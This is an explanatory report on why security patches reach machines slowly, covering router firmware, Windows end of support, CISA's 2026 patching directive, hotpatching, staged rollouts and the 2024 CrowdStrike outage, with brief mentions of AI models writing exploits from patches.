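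Eight years after the first fix, Quentin Kaiser, the researcher who described the flaw, estimated that more than 1.5 million devices in Belgium alone were still vulnerable. He based this rough estimate on routers he had tested from the country's main internet providers. Broadcom refused to give the flaw a CVE identifier, so anyone who relies on CVE lists to learn what needs patching would have missed it. Customers can't fix the problem because the provider controls the router's software. The best they can do is turn off its Wi-Fi and buy a separate device they can update.

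### When the maker stops issuing patches

Every route described so far depends on somebody still making patches. Software makers eventually stop supporting old versions, but people keep using them, often because the new version won't run on their computer. Windows 11, for example, requires a security chip that many Windows 10 machines lack.

Patches for newer versions of software can put older versions at greater risk. Windows 10 and Windows 11 share a lot of code, so an attacker who studies a Windows 11 patch may find a flaw that also exists in Windows 10. If Windows 10 gets no patch for that flaw, any machine still running it stays exposed.

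Microsoft has postponed this problem for home users. It ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025 and planned one more year of security updates. It has now extended those updates to 12 October 2027, and computers already enrolled will keep getting critical and important patches automatically, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Extends Windows 10 Security Support Until 2027 For Millions*. The updates are free for people who sign in with a Microsoft account, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft quietly extends Windows 10's extra security updates program for free*.

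Gelling (2026), in *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support*, writes that hundreds of millions of people can benefit from the extension. Only those who enrol will, because a Windows 10 computer outside the programme gets no updates. The people least likely to enrol are probably those who don't know that support has ended. Microsoft could reach more of them by enrolling every eligible machine automatically, though that would remove a reason to buy a newer computer.

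### The slowest step on each route

Most of the delay figures below come from a single flaw or a small sample, so they show where fixes stalled but not how long a typical fix takes.

| Route | Slowest step | Who controls it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browser | Waiting for a release | Browser maker | Median of 19 days for 18 Firefox fixes, before Mozilla sped up its releases |
| Windows, before release | Waiting for the second Tuesday | Microsoft | About 15 days on average, if fixes are ready at random times |
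| Windows with Autopatch, after release | Reaching the later rings and restarting | The organisation | 7 days to offer the patch to 90% of machines, forced restart on day 11 |
| Linux | Preparing the distribution's package | Distribution | At least 28 days for Copy Fail on several distributions |
| Android | Releasing the supplier's fix to phones | Phone maker | 89 days for the Dolby flaw on Pixel phones |
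| Embedded devices | Getting a complete fix into the device | Component maker, device maker and sometimes an internet provider | More than eight years for Broadcom's Wi-Fi flaw on some routers |
| Unsupported machines | No patch exists | Former maker | No end, unless the maker resumes patching or the owner replaces the machine |

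## How organisations choose what to patch, and the deadlines they face

Once a patch is out, whoever runs the affected machines decides when to install it. Many organisations take weeks or months, even when attackers are already using the flaw. In June 2026 the US government gave its civilian agencies a three-day deadline for the most dangerous cases.

### Why a patch waits after it arrives

An organisation first has to know which of its machines need the patch. Few have a complete list of their software, and even a complete list may not show the components inside each program. After the PHP2Shell flaws became public in October 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that PHP is often a hidden component of other software, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. Greig (2026) adds in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that it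 was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. If a contractor runs the system, the organisation also has to get the contractor to install the patch and then check that it did.

Organisations then test the patch. Kevin Jones, head of information security at the drug company Bayer, said they normally allow seven to ten days for a patch when no exploit is public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*. They try it on a few isolated systems before moving on to those that face the internet. Vendors had told Jones that attackers now need only six hours and 40 minutes, but this figure is second-hand and has no stated method.

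An organisation may also have to make other changes before it can apply a patch. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that PHP's maintainers released full updates for versions 8.2 and later and limited emergency fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1. An organisation whose payroll program runs only on PHP 7.3 would have to upgrade or replace that program first.

Approvals and maintenance windows can delay a patch more than testing does. Suppose a patch comes out on Wednesday 4 November and passes its tests a week later. The change committee approves it on Thursday the 12th, but the system can't go offline until the last Sunday of the month, the 29th. The patch is installed 25 days after its release, and testing took seven of those days.

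### Why one median is 43 days and another is 87

The 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's annual data breach report covers how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of exploited flaws. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so that surge can't explain the decline. However, organisations had more of these flaws to fix than before, when the median was 11, the news site CyberScoop reports.

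Infosecurity Magazine reports that Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found a median time to fix of 87 days for flaws known to have been exploited and 107 days for others. Moody's used February 2026 data from Bitsight, which rates companies' security, on flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

The figures differ partly because Verizon counts from the day a flaw is detected on an organisation's machines, while Moody's appears to count from the day it is disclosed. If a flaw is disclosed on 1 March, detected on 20 March and fixed on 2 May, the fix took 43 days by Verizon's method and 62 by Moody's.

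The two medians also seem to differ in whether they include unfixed flaws. Verizon's 43-day median presumably covers only fixed flaws, because organisations fixed fewer than half of the flaws (26%). If so, they fixed only about 13% of all the flaws within 43 days of detecting them. Moody's median seems to include unfixed flaws, because Infosecurity Magazine takes it to mean that half were still open after about three months.

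Even so, it is odd that Moody's reports half the flaws fixed in 87 days when Verizon reports only a quarter fully fixed. The most likely reason is that one forgotten machine stops a flaw from counting as fully fixed, while Bitsight mostly sees machines that face the internet, which organisations tend to patch first. The samples also differ. Verizon's data include more than a billion records from the security company Qualys, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Organisations that use such scanning services probably patch better than those that never scan for flaws.

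Both medians are much longer than the hours it takes some exploits to appear. If *h* in the exposure model were 87 days and an exploit existed on the day of the patch, the average machine would be exposed for about 125 days.

### Severity, evidence of attacks, and prediction

Organisations that can't install every patch at once have to rank them. The most common method uses severity scores, which run from 0 to 10 and reflect how easily an attacker could reach a flaw and how much harm they could do with it. These scores don't measure how likely an attack is. Many flaws also score near the top of the scale, which is partly why Copy Fail didn't stand out. Attackers use less severe flaws too. In June, CISA added a flaw in Cisco's network-management software to the KEV catalog although it scored only 6.5, according to the newsletter ENKVA.

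The KEV catalog, which CISA started in 2021, instead ranks flaws by evidence of attacks. Greig reports that CISA counts attempted attacks as well as successful ones, so a flaw can enter the catalog before anyone has confirmed a victim.

Exploit-prediction scores are meant to help organisations patch flaws before they are attacked. The best-known system, EPSS, estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, based on factors such as the product, the type of flaw and whether exploit code is public. Its statistical model is trained on past attacks, so if AI makes it worthwhile to attack kinds of flaw that criminals used to ignore, the scores for those flaws will be too low until the model has data from enough new attacks.

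All these methods work better when somebody has described the flaw in a standard form. For years the US National Vulnerability Database did this for nearly every CVE, adding a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. It has now cut its coverage because it could not keep up with the number of new flaws. A program that sorts patches by score may put an unscored flaw at the bottom. A missing product list can do more damage, because a scanner that relies on it won't find the flaw on the organisation's machines, so nobody will rank it.

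Organisations can fall back on the software maker's own rating, buy ratings from a company such as VulnCheck, or use those CISA publishes. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) states that the agency rates every CVE for how much control it gives an attacker and whether the attack can be automated. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, reports that these ratings cover only 45.8% of CVEs. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which claims that its own ratings cover 90%.

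### Twenty-six flaws out of 4,000

By mid-October 2026 Microsoft had disclosed more than 4,000 flaws that year, and 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the KEV catalog, which lists flaws known to have been exploited. Hackaday advises administrators to start with those 26. Organisations can deal with them quickly because they are only about 0.65% of the total.

A flaw enters the catalog only after somebody has noticed an attack, which is too late for the first victims. Those victims may now be numerous, since one attacker with AI agents broke into hundreds of organisations within about two days in the PaperCut campaign.

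The share of flaws that attackers exploit also partly reflects how hard it used to be to write exploits. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 8 of 21 Windows patches, including one for a flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". If the same proportion held for all 4,000 Microsoft flaws, attackers could exploit more than 1,500. This estimate is far too crude to be a forecast, because all 21 patches were for the Windows kernel, but the true number is surely well above 26.

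Attackers may have no use for most flaws. Someone with one reliable way to take over Windows gains little from a hundred more, and Google's researchers still saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Evidence of exploitation therefore remains an excellent reason to patch a flaw immediately. A lack of such evidence never proved that a flaw was safe, and it is now a weaker reason to leave one unpatched for months.

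Windows administrators have less to choose between, because each monthly update contains all the operating system's fixes. Installing the fix for one exploited flaw also installs the others, so the ranking mainly determines how soon to install the whole update.

### Directive 26-04

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets patching deadlines for federal civilian agencies. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies must also meet the deadlines on systems that others run for them. The directive replaced one from 2021 that gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws listed in the KEV catalog and six months to fix older ones, according to Tenable. The 2021 directive carried no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

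The new deadlines depend on four questions:

- Is the machine publicly exposed, so that strangers can reach it over the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the vulnerable software, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers, which fit into eight rows:

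| In KEV catalog | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline if partial control | Deadline if total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
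| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, and check for a break-in |

The three-day deadline applies when at least three of the four dangers are present. A flaw that no one has attacked yet can therefore get this deadline if it is on an exposed machine, is open to automated attack and could give an attacker total control. This partly solves the problem of the first victims.

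Agencies get much more time to fix a flaw on an internal machine if nobody is known to have exploited it. The flaw behind WannaCry let attackers automate the attack and take total control of a machine. An agency would have had 60 days to fix it on a computer that the internet couldn't reach, and WannaCry arrived on day 59. A group had published the stolen exploit in April, so CISA might well have listed the flaw before the attack, which would have shortened the deadline.

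The Windows flaws that Mythos Preview exploited could get even longer deadlines. An attacker can use them to take total control of a machine, but only if they can already run programs on it, which makes an attack harder to automate from start to finish. If CISA rated such a flaw as not automatable and nobody had reported an attack, an agency could leave it unpatched on an internal computer until the next major upgrade, though a monthly Windows update would usually fix it sooner.

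Agencies must be meeting all these deadlines by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive. According to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, cloud companies that serve the government must adopt related rules by the same date, and scanning their systems once a month will no longer be enough.

### PHP2Shell on two servers

A hypothetical agency with two PHP servers, one open to the internet and one internal, shows how the deadlines move. PHP's maintainers released the patch on 21 October, when CISA said it had seen no exploitation. CISA added the flaws to the KEV catalog on 26 October. The flaws can give an attacker total control, but it is less clear whether the attack can be automated. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, the security company CrowdStrike thought a universal exploit unlikely because attackers have to adapt their code to each PHP version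 and application, but it thought they could write reliable exploits for common configurations.

If the directive's deadlines had already applied in full, and ran from the patch until the listing and from the listing afterwards, they would have been:

| | Internet-facing server | Internal server |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October, if automatable | 24 October | 20 December |
| 21 October, if not automatable | 4 November | Next major upgrade |
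| 26 October, if automatable | 29 October, with a check | 29 October, with a check |
| 26 October, if not automatable | 29 October, with a check | 9 November |

CISA set 29 October as the deadline and required the check. For the internal server, the listing could bring the deadline forward by more than seven weeks, even though the server itself had not changed. An agency can also get more time to patch a server by taking it off the internet, Inside Privacy reports.

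A patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, as CISA points out in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, so an agency also has to check for a break-in. CISA's guidance gives agencies two hours from the listing to work out which systems are affected. By the end of the first day they should have copied the evidence and then installed critical patches. Copying comes first because some evidence exists only in the computer's memory, and a restart would erase it. Agencies have until the third day to analyse the evidence and write a report. For PHP2Shell they would need to look back to at least 17 October, when Amazon recorded the first attempt, nine days before the listing.

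### India's deadlines and Europe's duties on makers

India has gone further than the US. Its national cybersecurity team, CERT-In, expects organisations to patch exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours, critical flaws on exposed systems within a day and high-severity flaws within five days. Bayer, which usually takes seven to ten days to test and roll out patches, would miss all three deadlines.

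The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the main burden on the companies that make products. As adopted in 2024, it requires them to report an exploited flaw to the authorities within 24 hours of learning about it, starting in September 2026. For products that go on sale from December 2027, they must also fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years.

These approaches address different delays. A 12-hour deadline might have hurried the organisations that left PHP unpatched after the fix came out, but it can't help the owner of a Belgian router that has no complete fix. A duty on the maker could help the buyers of future routers, but it wouldn't shorten the delay at a factory that receives a patch promptly and installs it a year later.

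Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners told Infosecurity Magazine that India's rule could become "a logistical nightmare" for global organisations, which need approvals from people in several time zones. He also worries that it will encourage rushed fixes. He thinks Europe is right to hold makers responsible, but doubts that compliance alone will shorten the time attackers have.

### Is three days achievable?

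CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes a post by Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline yet.

He also expects three-day deadlines to come up often. These are calendar days, so a flaw that CISA lists on a Friday must be fixed by Monday. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says the limits are shorter than those of most mature companies.

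*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers are using but CISA hasn't yet listed. For a zero-day, an agency may therefore have no patch to install by the deadline.

CISA replies that few flaws will be this urgent. It analysed the flaws at one agency and found that about 1% needed fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior official at CISA, said it had chosen three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet the longer deadline, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three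 weeks.

For an agency with 10,000 open flaws, those proportions would mean about 100 to fix in three days and more than 6,000 to postpone. That looks manageable if a few patches fix all 100, but much less so if the flaws are spread over 100 systems with different owners. CISA hasn't named the agency those proportions come from, and other agencies may have more machines facing the internet.

The 1% share is also likely to grow if exploits keep getting easier to develop. More flaws would enter the KEV catalog, and more attacks would count as automatable, so flaws that now have deadlines of 14 or 60 days would move into the three-day tier. If the share rose to 5%, the same agency would have 500 urgent flaws. CISA plans to review the deadlines every fiscal year, but it can't relax them to suit the agencies' workload without giving attackers more time.

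## Ways to deliver a patch faster and to everyone at once

An agency with three days to install a patch can lose most of that time waiting for a chance to restart its machines. Its deadline also doesn't shorten the weeks a finished fix may wait for release. Software makers can remove some of these delays by changing how they deliver patches.

### Smaller releases, more often

If a maker releases updates every *n* days and finishes fixes at random times, the average fix waits *n*/2 days for the next release. Until May 2026, Firefox had two scheduled releases every four weeks, a major version and a dot release halfway between, so a fix that could go into either would have waited a week on average. The weekly schedule halved that to three and a half days. The real gain was probably smaller because, according to Meehan, Mozilla was already averaging more than one dot release per cycle, though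 at unpredictable times.

The 18 Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test waited a median of 19 days, much longer than a week. Most of them presumably missed the next available release. Developers normally add a change to a version of Firefox that is still in development, and for it to ship sooner, someone has to copy it into an earlier version, which Mozilla calls an uplift. Extra dot releases help only uplifted fixes, while releasing a major version every two weeks, as Mozilla began doing in September, helps the rest as well. Borisov explains in *Firefox to Test a Two-Week Release Cycle Starting in September* that the shorter cycle should also reduce the pressure for uplifts. Mozilla describes the new schedule as an experiment, so it may change again.

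According to Help Net Security's *Google speeds up Chrome updates with new security-focused release cycle*, Google argues that Chrome's new two-week versions will cause less disruption because each contains fewer changes, and that faults will be easier to trace. The claim about tracing faults is convincing, since engineers looking for the cause of a crash have about half as many changes to search. But the same changes still ship each month, so users may not see fewer faults overall. Chromebooks get each version only after separate testing, according to Google's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*.

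Release frequency matters more as the number of fixes grows. Mozilla fixed more than 420 Firefox flaws in one month in spring 2026, compared with 76 in March, according to Clubic's *Firefox : bientôt des mises à jour toutes les 2 semaines* (2026). If every fix sat in the public code for 19 days before release, an attacker would have had about 47 unreleased fixes to study at any time in March, and about 270 at the higher rate. Cutting the wait to a week would reduce the 270 to about 100. Many of those fixes would be for minor flaws, but attackers need to find only one flaw they can use.

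More frequent releases don't shorten the wait for a restart, so someone who restarts Firefox every two weeks would gain little even from daily releases.

### Releasing the source and the update together

Mozilla restricts access to the report of a security flaw, but puts the fix in public code before users can install it. A project can instead write, review and test the fix in a private copy of its code, build an update for every supported version, and publish the source and the updates at the same time. This doesn't get the fix to users any sooner, but it keeps attackers from studying the fix before users can install it.

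Drupal's developers released patched versions of Drupal together in May 2026, on a date they had announced in advance. Miggo still had a working exploit within an hour, but administrators could start patching as soon as Miggo could start using its model to write one. Google has instead sped up Chrome's releases. Mason and Ravichandran write that faster releases shorten the time between a public fix and its delivery, which reduces the attacker's head start but doesn't remove it.

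Private fixes get fewer reviewers. Many projects also test their code on public servers, where anyone could read the change, so they would need separate machines for security work. The hardest problem is how to handle downstream makers, who build their own products on the code. Suppose a project with 20 downstream makers prepares a fix privately. If it shares the fix with all 20, they can release their updates on the same day, but any of them can leak it. If it shares the fix with none, each maker's users are exposed from the day the fix is published until that maker releases an update.

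PHP's maintainers kept their fix for PHP2Shell private, but it leaked early. Keeping a fix private until release would be even harder for the Linux kernel, because its security team refuses to notify any distribution in advance. Nor can a distribution ship a corrected kernel and withhold the source for a month, because the kernel's licence entitles recipients to the source. Withholding it would only slow attackers down anyway, since Mythos Preview wrote its Windows exploits from compiled programs.

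### Patching a program while it runs

A hotpatch updates software without a restart. Windows and Linux hotpatches work in much the same way. The update loads corrected versions of the faulty functions into memory, then changes the start of each old function so that the computer jumps to the new one. Linux moves each process to the new code only when the process isn't in the middle of an old function, because running a mix of old and new code might crash it.

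Hotpatching doesn't speed up anything before installation, so a routine Windows hotpatch still waits for the second Tuesday of the month.

Some changes are hard to make with a hotpatch. Take the program that copies a user's name into a space for 64 characters. A hotpatch can easily replace the copying function with one that checks the name's length first. But if the developers instead fix the flaw by storing the length in each user's record, the records already in memory have no place for it, and the new code would read whatever data is in that position. A restart avoids the problem because the program rebuilds all its records. Without a restart, a programmer has to write extra code to convert the old records or store the lengths elsewhere.

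In *Ksplice* (2009), Arnold and Kaashoek tested an early hotpatching system for Linux on 64 significant kernel security patches from May 2005 to May 2008. The system could apply 56 of them without any new code, and the other eight needed an average of about 17 extra lines each. So hotpatching can handle nearly any kernel fix if an expert has time to prepare it. But those 64 patches covered three years, whereas a single Debian kernel update in 2026 listed more than 1,200 flaws. Suppliers also have to build and test hotpatches for each kernel version they cover, so they tend to concentrate on the most serious flaws.

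Canonical, Red Hat, SUSE and Oracle all offer hotpatches for the Linux kernel, mostly to paying customers. In 2026 Microsoft made Windows hotpatches the default in Windows Autopatch for eligible machines, generally those running recent business editions. Every third month these machines install an ordinary update and restart, and the hotpatches for the next two months build on that update, so there are four planned restarts a year instead of twelve. Updates to drivers, firmware and .NET may still require extra restarts, as may any Windows fix that Microsoft can't turn into a hotpatch.

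### Updating a list instead of the program

Browser makers can block a bad certificate without changing the browser's code. A certificate is a file that a website presents to prove its identity, signed with a secret key by a company called a certificate authority. Each browser checks certificates against a list of those it must reject. To block another, the maker adds it to the list. Running browsers download the new list in the background and can use it without restarting, because they already have the code that reads it.

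In 2014, Google used its list to block unauthorised certificates that an Indian organisation had issued for several Google domains (SecurityWeek, *Fake Google Digital Certificates Issued by Indian Organization*). The eMudhra case in October 2026 was a harder test because eight of the company's keys were guessable, and anyone could use six of them to forge a certificate for any website.

Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October. By 22:59 its block on eMudhra certificates had reached all Firefox users with standard settings, according to Mozilla's timeline as reproduced by eMudhra (2026), though presumably only those with Firefox running. Chrome's block reportedly went out within two hours, and its users didn't have to update or restart either, according to The Indian Express' *Why Google, Mozilla, other browsers blocked eMudhra certificates over security lapse*. Apple and Android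 devices got a block on 19 October and Microsoft followed on the 20th, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*.

When Mozilla made the incident public on 20 October, Chrome and Firefox users had already been protected for more than two days. As with a patch, the fix revealed the flaw, since someone watching the lists could have noticed the new entries, looked up the certificates and guessed the keys. But most copies of the two browsers were already safe. The keys had, however, been guessable since April 2025. Nobody knows whether anyone used them in that time, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026).

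The browser makers could act this quickly partly because the block broke no legitimate sites. eMudhra says nobody had ever issued a website's certificate with the eight keys. Withdrawing trust from the root certificate above them was more disruptive, because about 30,000 certificates in use by customers depended on it. Google scheduled that change to Chrome for 27 October, ten days after the report, according to Mint's *eMudhra intermediate CA certificates compromised* (2026).

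Other software was harder to protect. The version of curl that comes with macOS still accepted the certificates after Apple had blocked them, because it checks its own file of trusted companies and ignores cancellations, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers*. Cloudflare learned of the problem at about 17:00 UTC on 19 October and took about 26 hours to protect its content network and related services. It pointed out that browser makers could cancel certificates quickly, while other operators had hundreds of applications to update. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda warned that the clean-up could be harder than it was for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, according to Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026).

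One possible improvement is upki, a project that Canonical is developing with Cloudflare's support. It would quickly update the list of companies a computer trusts, much as browsers already do with theirs. That could help servers and desktop programs, but not a payment terminal or router whose maker never adds the software.

A data update can only block things that a program already has code to check. For example, a new entry in a list of certificates can't add a missing length check to Firefox's JavaScript engine, so most flaws still need new code. Even in the eMudhra case, Mozilla had to release new versions of Firefox for people whose settings might have stopped the list from updating.

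### Sending the patch first and the key later

Faster releases still give some people the patch before others, and attackers can be among the first. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng, 2008) showed how attackers could use a patch against people who don't have it yet. The researchers' software compared the old and new versions of a program to find checks that the patch had added, then used a solver to calculate an input that would fail one of them. The same input would trigger the flaw in the old version, which lacked the check. The software did this in minutes for patches to five Microsoft programs.

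Some of these inputs only crashed the program. The method also worked only on patches that added a check, so it was far less general than a language model. Brumley and colleagues still warned that an attacker who got a patch early could attack the many computers that Windows Update had not yet reached. As defences, they considered obscuring patches, encrypting them and distributing them faster.

A software maker could obscure a patch by adding many meaningless changes around the real one. This makes the update larger and harder to test, and attackers can still compare how the patched and unpatched versions behave. It also relies on attackers giving up before they find the real change, which is less likely when they can run an AI model on every change.

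Encryption would work like this:

1. The maker builds the patch for every supported version and locks it with a random key, which need only be 32 bytes long.
2. Machines download the locked patch over several days and store it. Nobody without the key can read it, including attackers.
3. When most machines have the locked patch, the maker publishes the key.
4. Each machine downloads the key, unlocks the patch and installs it.

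The scheme works because the key is tiny. Sending a 500-megabyte patch to a billion computers takes 500 million gigabytes of data, but sending the key to all of them takes only 32 gigabytes, plus connection overhead. The games store Steam similarly lets customers download encrypted copies of a new game early, then unlocks them all on the release date.

Security patches are harder to deliver this way because attackers get the key too. A laptop that is switched off when the maker publishes the key stays vulnerable until its owner turns it on, while attackers can start comparing the patched and unpatched versions immediately. Machines that must restart to install the patch also stay vulnerable until they do.

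Organisations also couldn't test a patch until they could unlock it, so a company that needs seven days for testing would still need seven days after the key came out. The maker could give customers the key early, but an attacker could become a customer to get it. If companies skipped testing instead, a faulty patch could disrupt them all at once.

Locking an update to open-source software is pointless if the fix is visible in public code, so the project would also have to prepare the fix privately. While the locked patch spreads, everyone remains exposed to anyone who already knows about the flaw. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the maker should release a usable patch immediately instead of waiting days for more machines to download the locked one.

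No major browser or operating-system maker is known to distribute its security patches this way. It would help most with a flaw that nobody else knows about, on machines that are always online and can install the patch without testing or a restart. Those machines are already among the quickest to update.

### Passing patches from machine to machine

*Planet Scale Software Updates* (Gkantsidis and colleagues, 2006) analysed a year of Windows Update records covering more than 300 million computers. According to Brumley and colleagues' summary, about 80% of the internet addresses in the study checked for a new patch within 24 hours. These figures are 20 years old, but they suggest that encryption would have gained little for most of those machines, because they were already learning of a new patch within about a day.

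The same study considered peer-to-peer delivery, in which computers pass patches to each other. If each machine with the patch sends it to one more machine every ten minutes, the number of copies doubles every ten minutes. Thirty doublings turn one copy into more than a billion, so in theory the whole world could have the patch in five hours. In practice, machines are often switched off, and home connections can be slow to send data. Peer-to-peer delivery also creates a security risk, because a computer that asks an unknown machine for a patch reveals that it doesn't have it.

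Since 2015, a feature called Delivery Optimization has let Windows fetch parts of updates from other computers. Machines in an office can use it to avoid each downloading the same file over the internet. This makes the download faster, but an administrator still has to approve the patch and someone has to restart the machines.

Researchers were interested in speed partly because of worms, programs that use each infected machine to attack more. Vojnović and Ganesh modelled the race between worms and patches in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts, and Patches*, first published in 2005. They found that the number of infected machines grows exponentially with the ratio of the worm's speed to the patching speed.

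A simplified version shows why. Suppose a worm initially doubles its victims every *d* hours, while patching halves the number of vulnerable machines every *h* hours. The worm slows down as it finds fewer vulnerable machines. If it starts on *I*₀ machines, patching begins at the same moment, and only a small share of all machines ever becomes infected, the final number of victims is about

*I*₀ × e^(*h*/*d*)

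With 100 machines infected at the start, a doubling time of 2 hours and a halving time *h* of 10 hours, the worm infects about 15,000 machines in total. If *h* is 5 hours instead, it infects about 1,200. Patching twice as fast therefore cuts the number of infected machines by more than 90%, whereas it only halves the danger in the exposure model with an exploit ready at release.

Fast worms leave almost no time to deliver a patch. Infections by the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute, so patching that began with the outbreak could not have contained it. Microsoft had released the patch six months earlier. Vojnović and Ganesh concluded that automatic patching could work if defenders also limited how fast a worm could scan for machines to infect.

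Their model fits WannaCry better than it fits the PaperCut campaign. The PaperCut attacker worked through a list of targets from a few machines, and the victims' servers didn't attack others. In a campaign like that, the exposure formula is a better guide to what faster patching would achieve.

### What a private fix could save Firefox users

The formula for average exposure, *B* + *h*/ln 2, can show what Firefox would gain by keeping its fixes private until release. With the 19-day median wait that Xiao and colleagues found, an attacker who spotted a fix at once and had a model as capable as Mythos Preview could have had an exploit about 19 days before users had the patch, which makes *B* about 19 days.

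Nobody has published *h*, the time in which the share of unpatched browsers halves, for these Firefox releases, so this example assumes 2 days. With *B* at 19 days, the average exposure is 19 + 2.9, or about 22 days. If Mozilla published the source and the update together, *B* would fall to zero and the average to about 3 days. If users restarted twice as quickly instead, the average would fall by only about a day and a half, because nearly all the exposure comes before the release. More frequent releases could cut *B* to 7 days and the average to about 10, which is nearly two-thirds of the reduction from publishing together, without any secrecy.

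This is close to the worst case for users, because a real attacker may not recognise the fix or manage to exploit the flaw. The median also does not show differences between individual fixes, and Mozilla has shortened the wait since then. Developing a fix in private would not protect users from someone who had found the flaw independently, and would expose them to that person for longer if it delayed the release.

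## The dangers of fast automatic updates

A system that can patch a billion machines in a few hours can break them just as quickly. A bad update may be a mistake by the software's maker or a malicious version released by someone who has taken over the maker's account or equipment. Many of the delays that leave machines exposed to attackers exist to catch such updates.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

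CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Its main program, the sensor, runs inside the Windows kernel and starts early each time the machine boots. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company updated the sensor in two ways. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent customers descriptions of new attack techniques, but did not release these in stages. The descriptions were data, not code, and the company hadn't put them through the same internal tests and reviews as its software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

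At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two new descriptions. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that their format had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody had noticed the mismatch because every earlier description accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. One of the new descriptions required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. Because the sensor ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows. An automatic checker had approved the file because it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values.

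CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's estimate that the file had by then affected about 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them crashed at every start before they could download a correction, so someone had to delete the file by hand. It took ten days for about 99% of the sensors to come back online.

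Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind were no safer, because that choice covered only the program. The July file was a data update, like the lists with which browsers blocked eMudhra's certificates, and new data can trigger a mistake that has been in the program for months.

CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check how many values it has. The company also sends new descriptions to a small group first, watches for crashes, and then widens the group or withdraws the update. Customers can choose when and where to accept these updates. If the company had sent the July file to 1% of machines and watched for an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The others would have received the new descriptions an hour later.

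### How small the first group can be

A staged rollout works if the first group is large enough to show the fault. If a fault affects a share *q* of all machines, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* machines chosen at random is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, releasing it first to 1,000 machines gives only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, while releasing it to 30,000 gives a 95% chance. A software maker with 100 million users can therefore test an update quite thoroughly while putting only 0.03% of them at risk. A company that tries an update on 25 of its own computers has only a 22% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in a hundred. Its test is mainly useful for finding conflicts with software that few others run.

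The drawback of releasing a patch in stages is that attackers can get it as soon as the first group does. If a maker uses four stages of a day each, the last group waits three days while attackers study the patch. With six-hour stages, it waits 18 hours. Six hours would have been enough to catch the CrowdStrike fault, which appeared almost immediately, but not a fault that appears only when a company runs its payroll at the end of the month. Windows Autopatch's preset stages take days, which made more sense when attackers needed weeks to develop an exploit.

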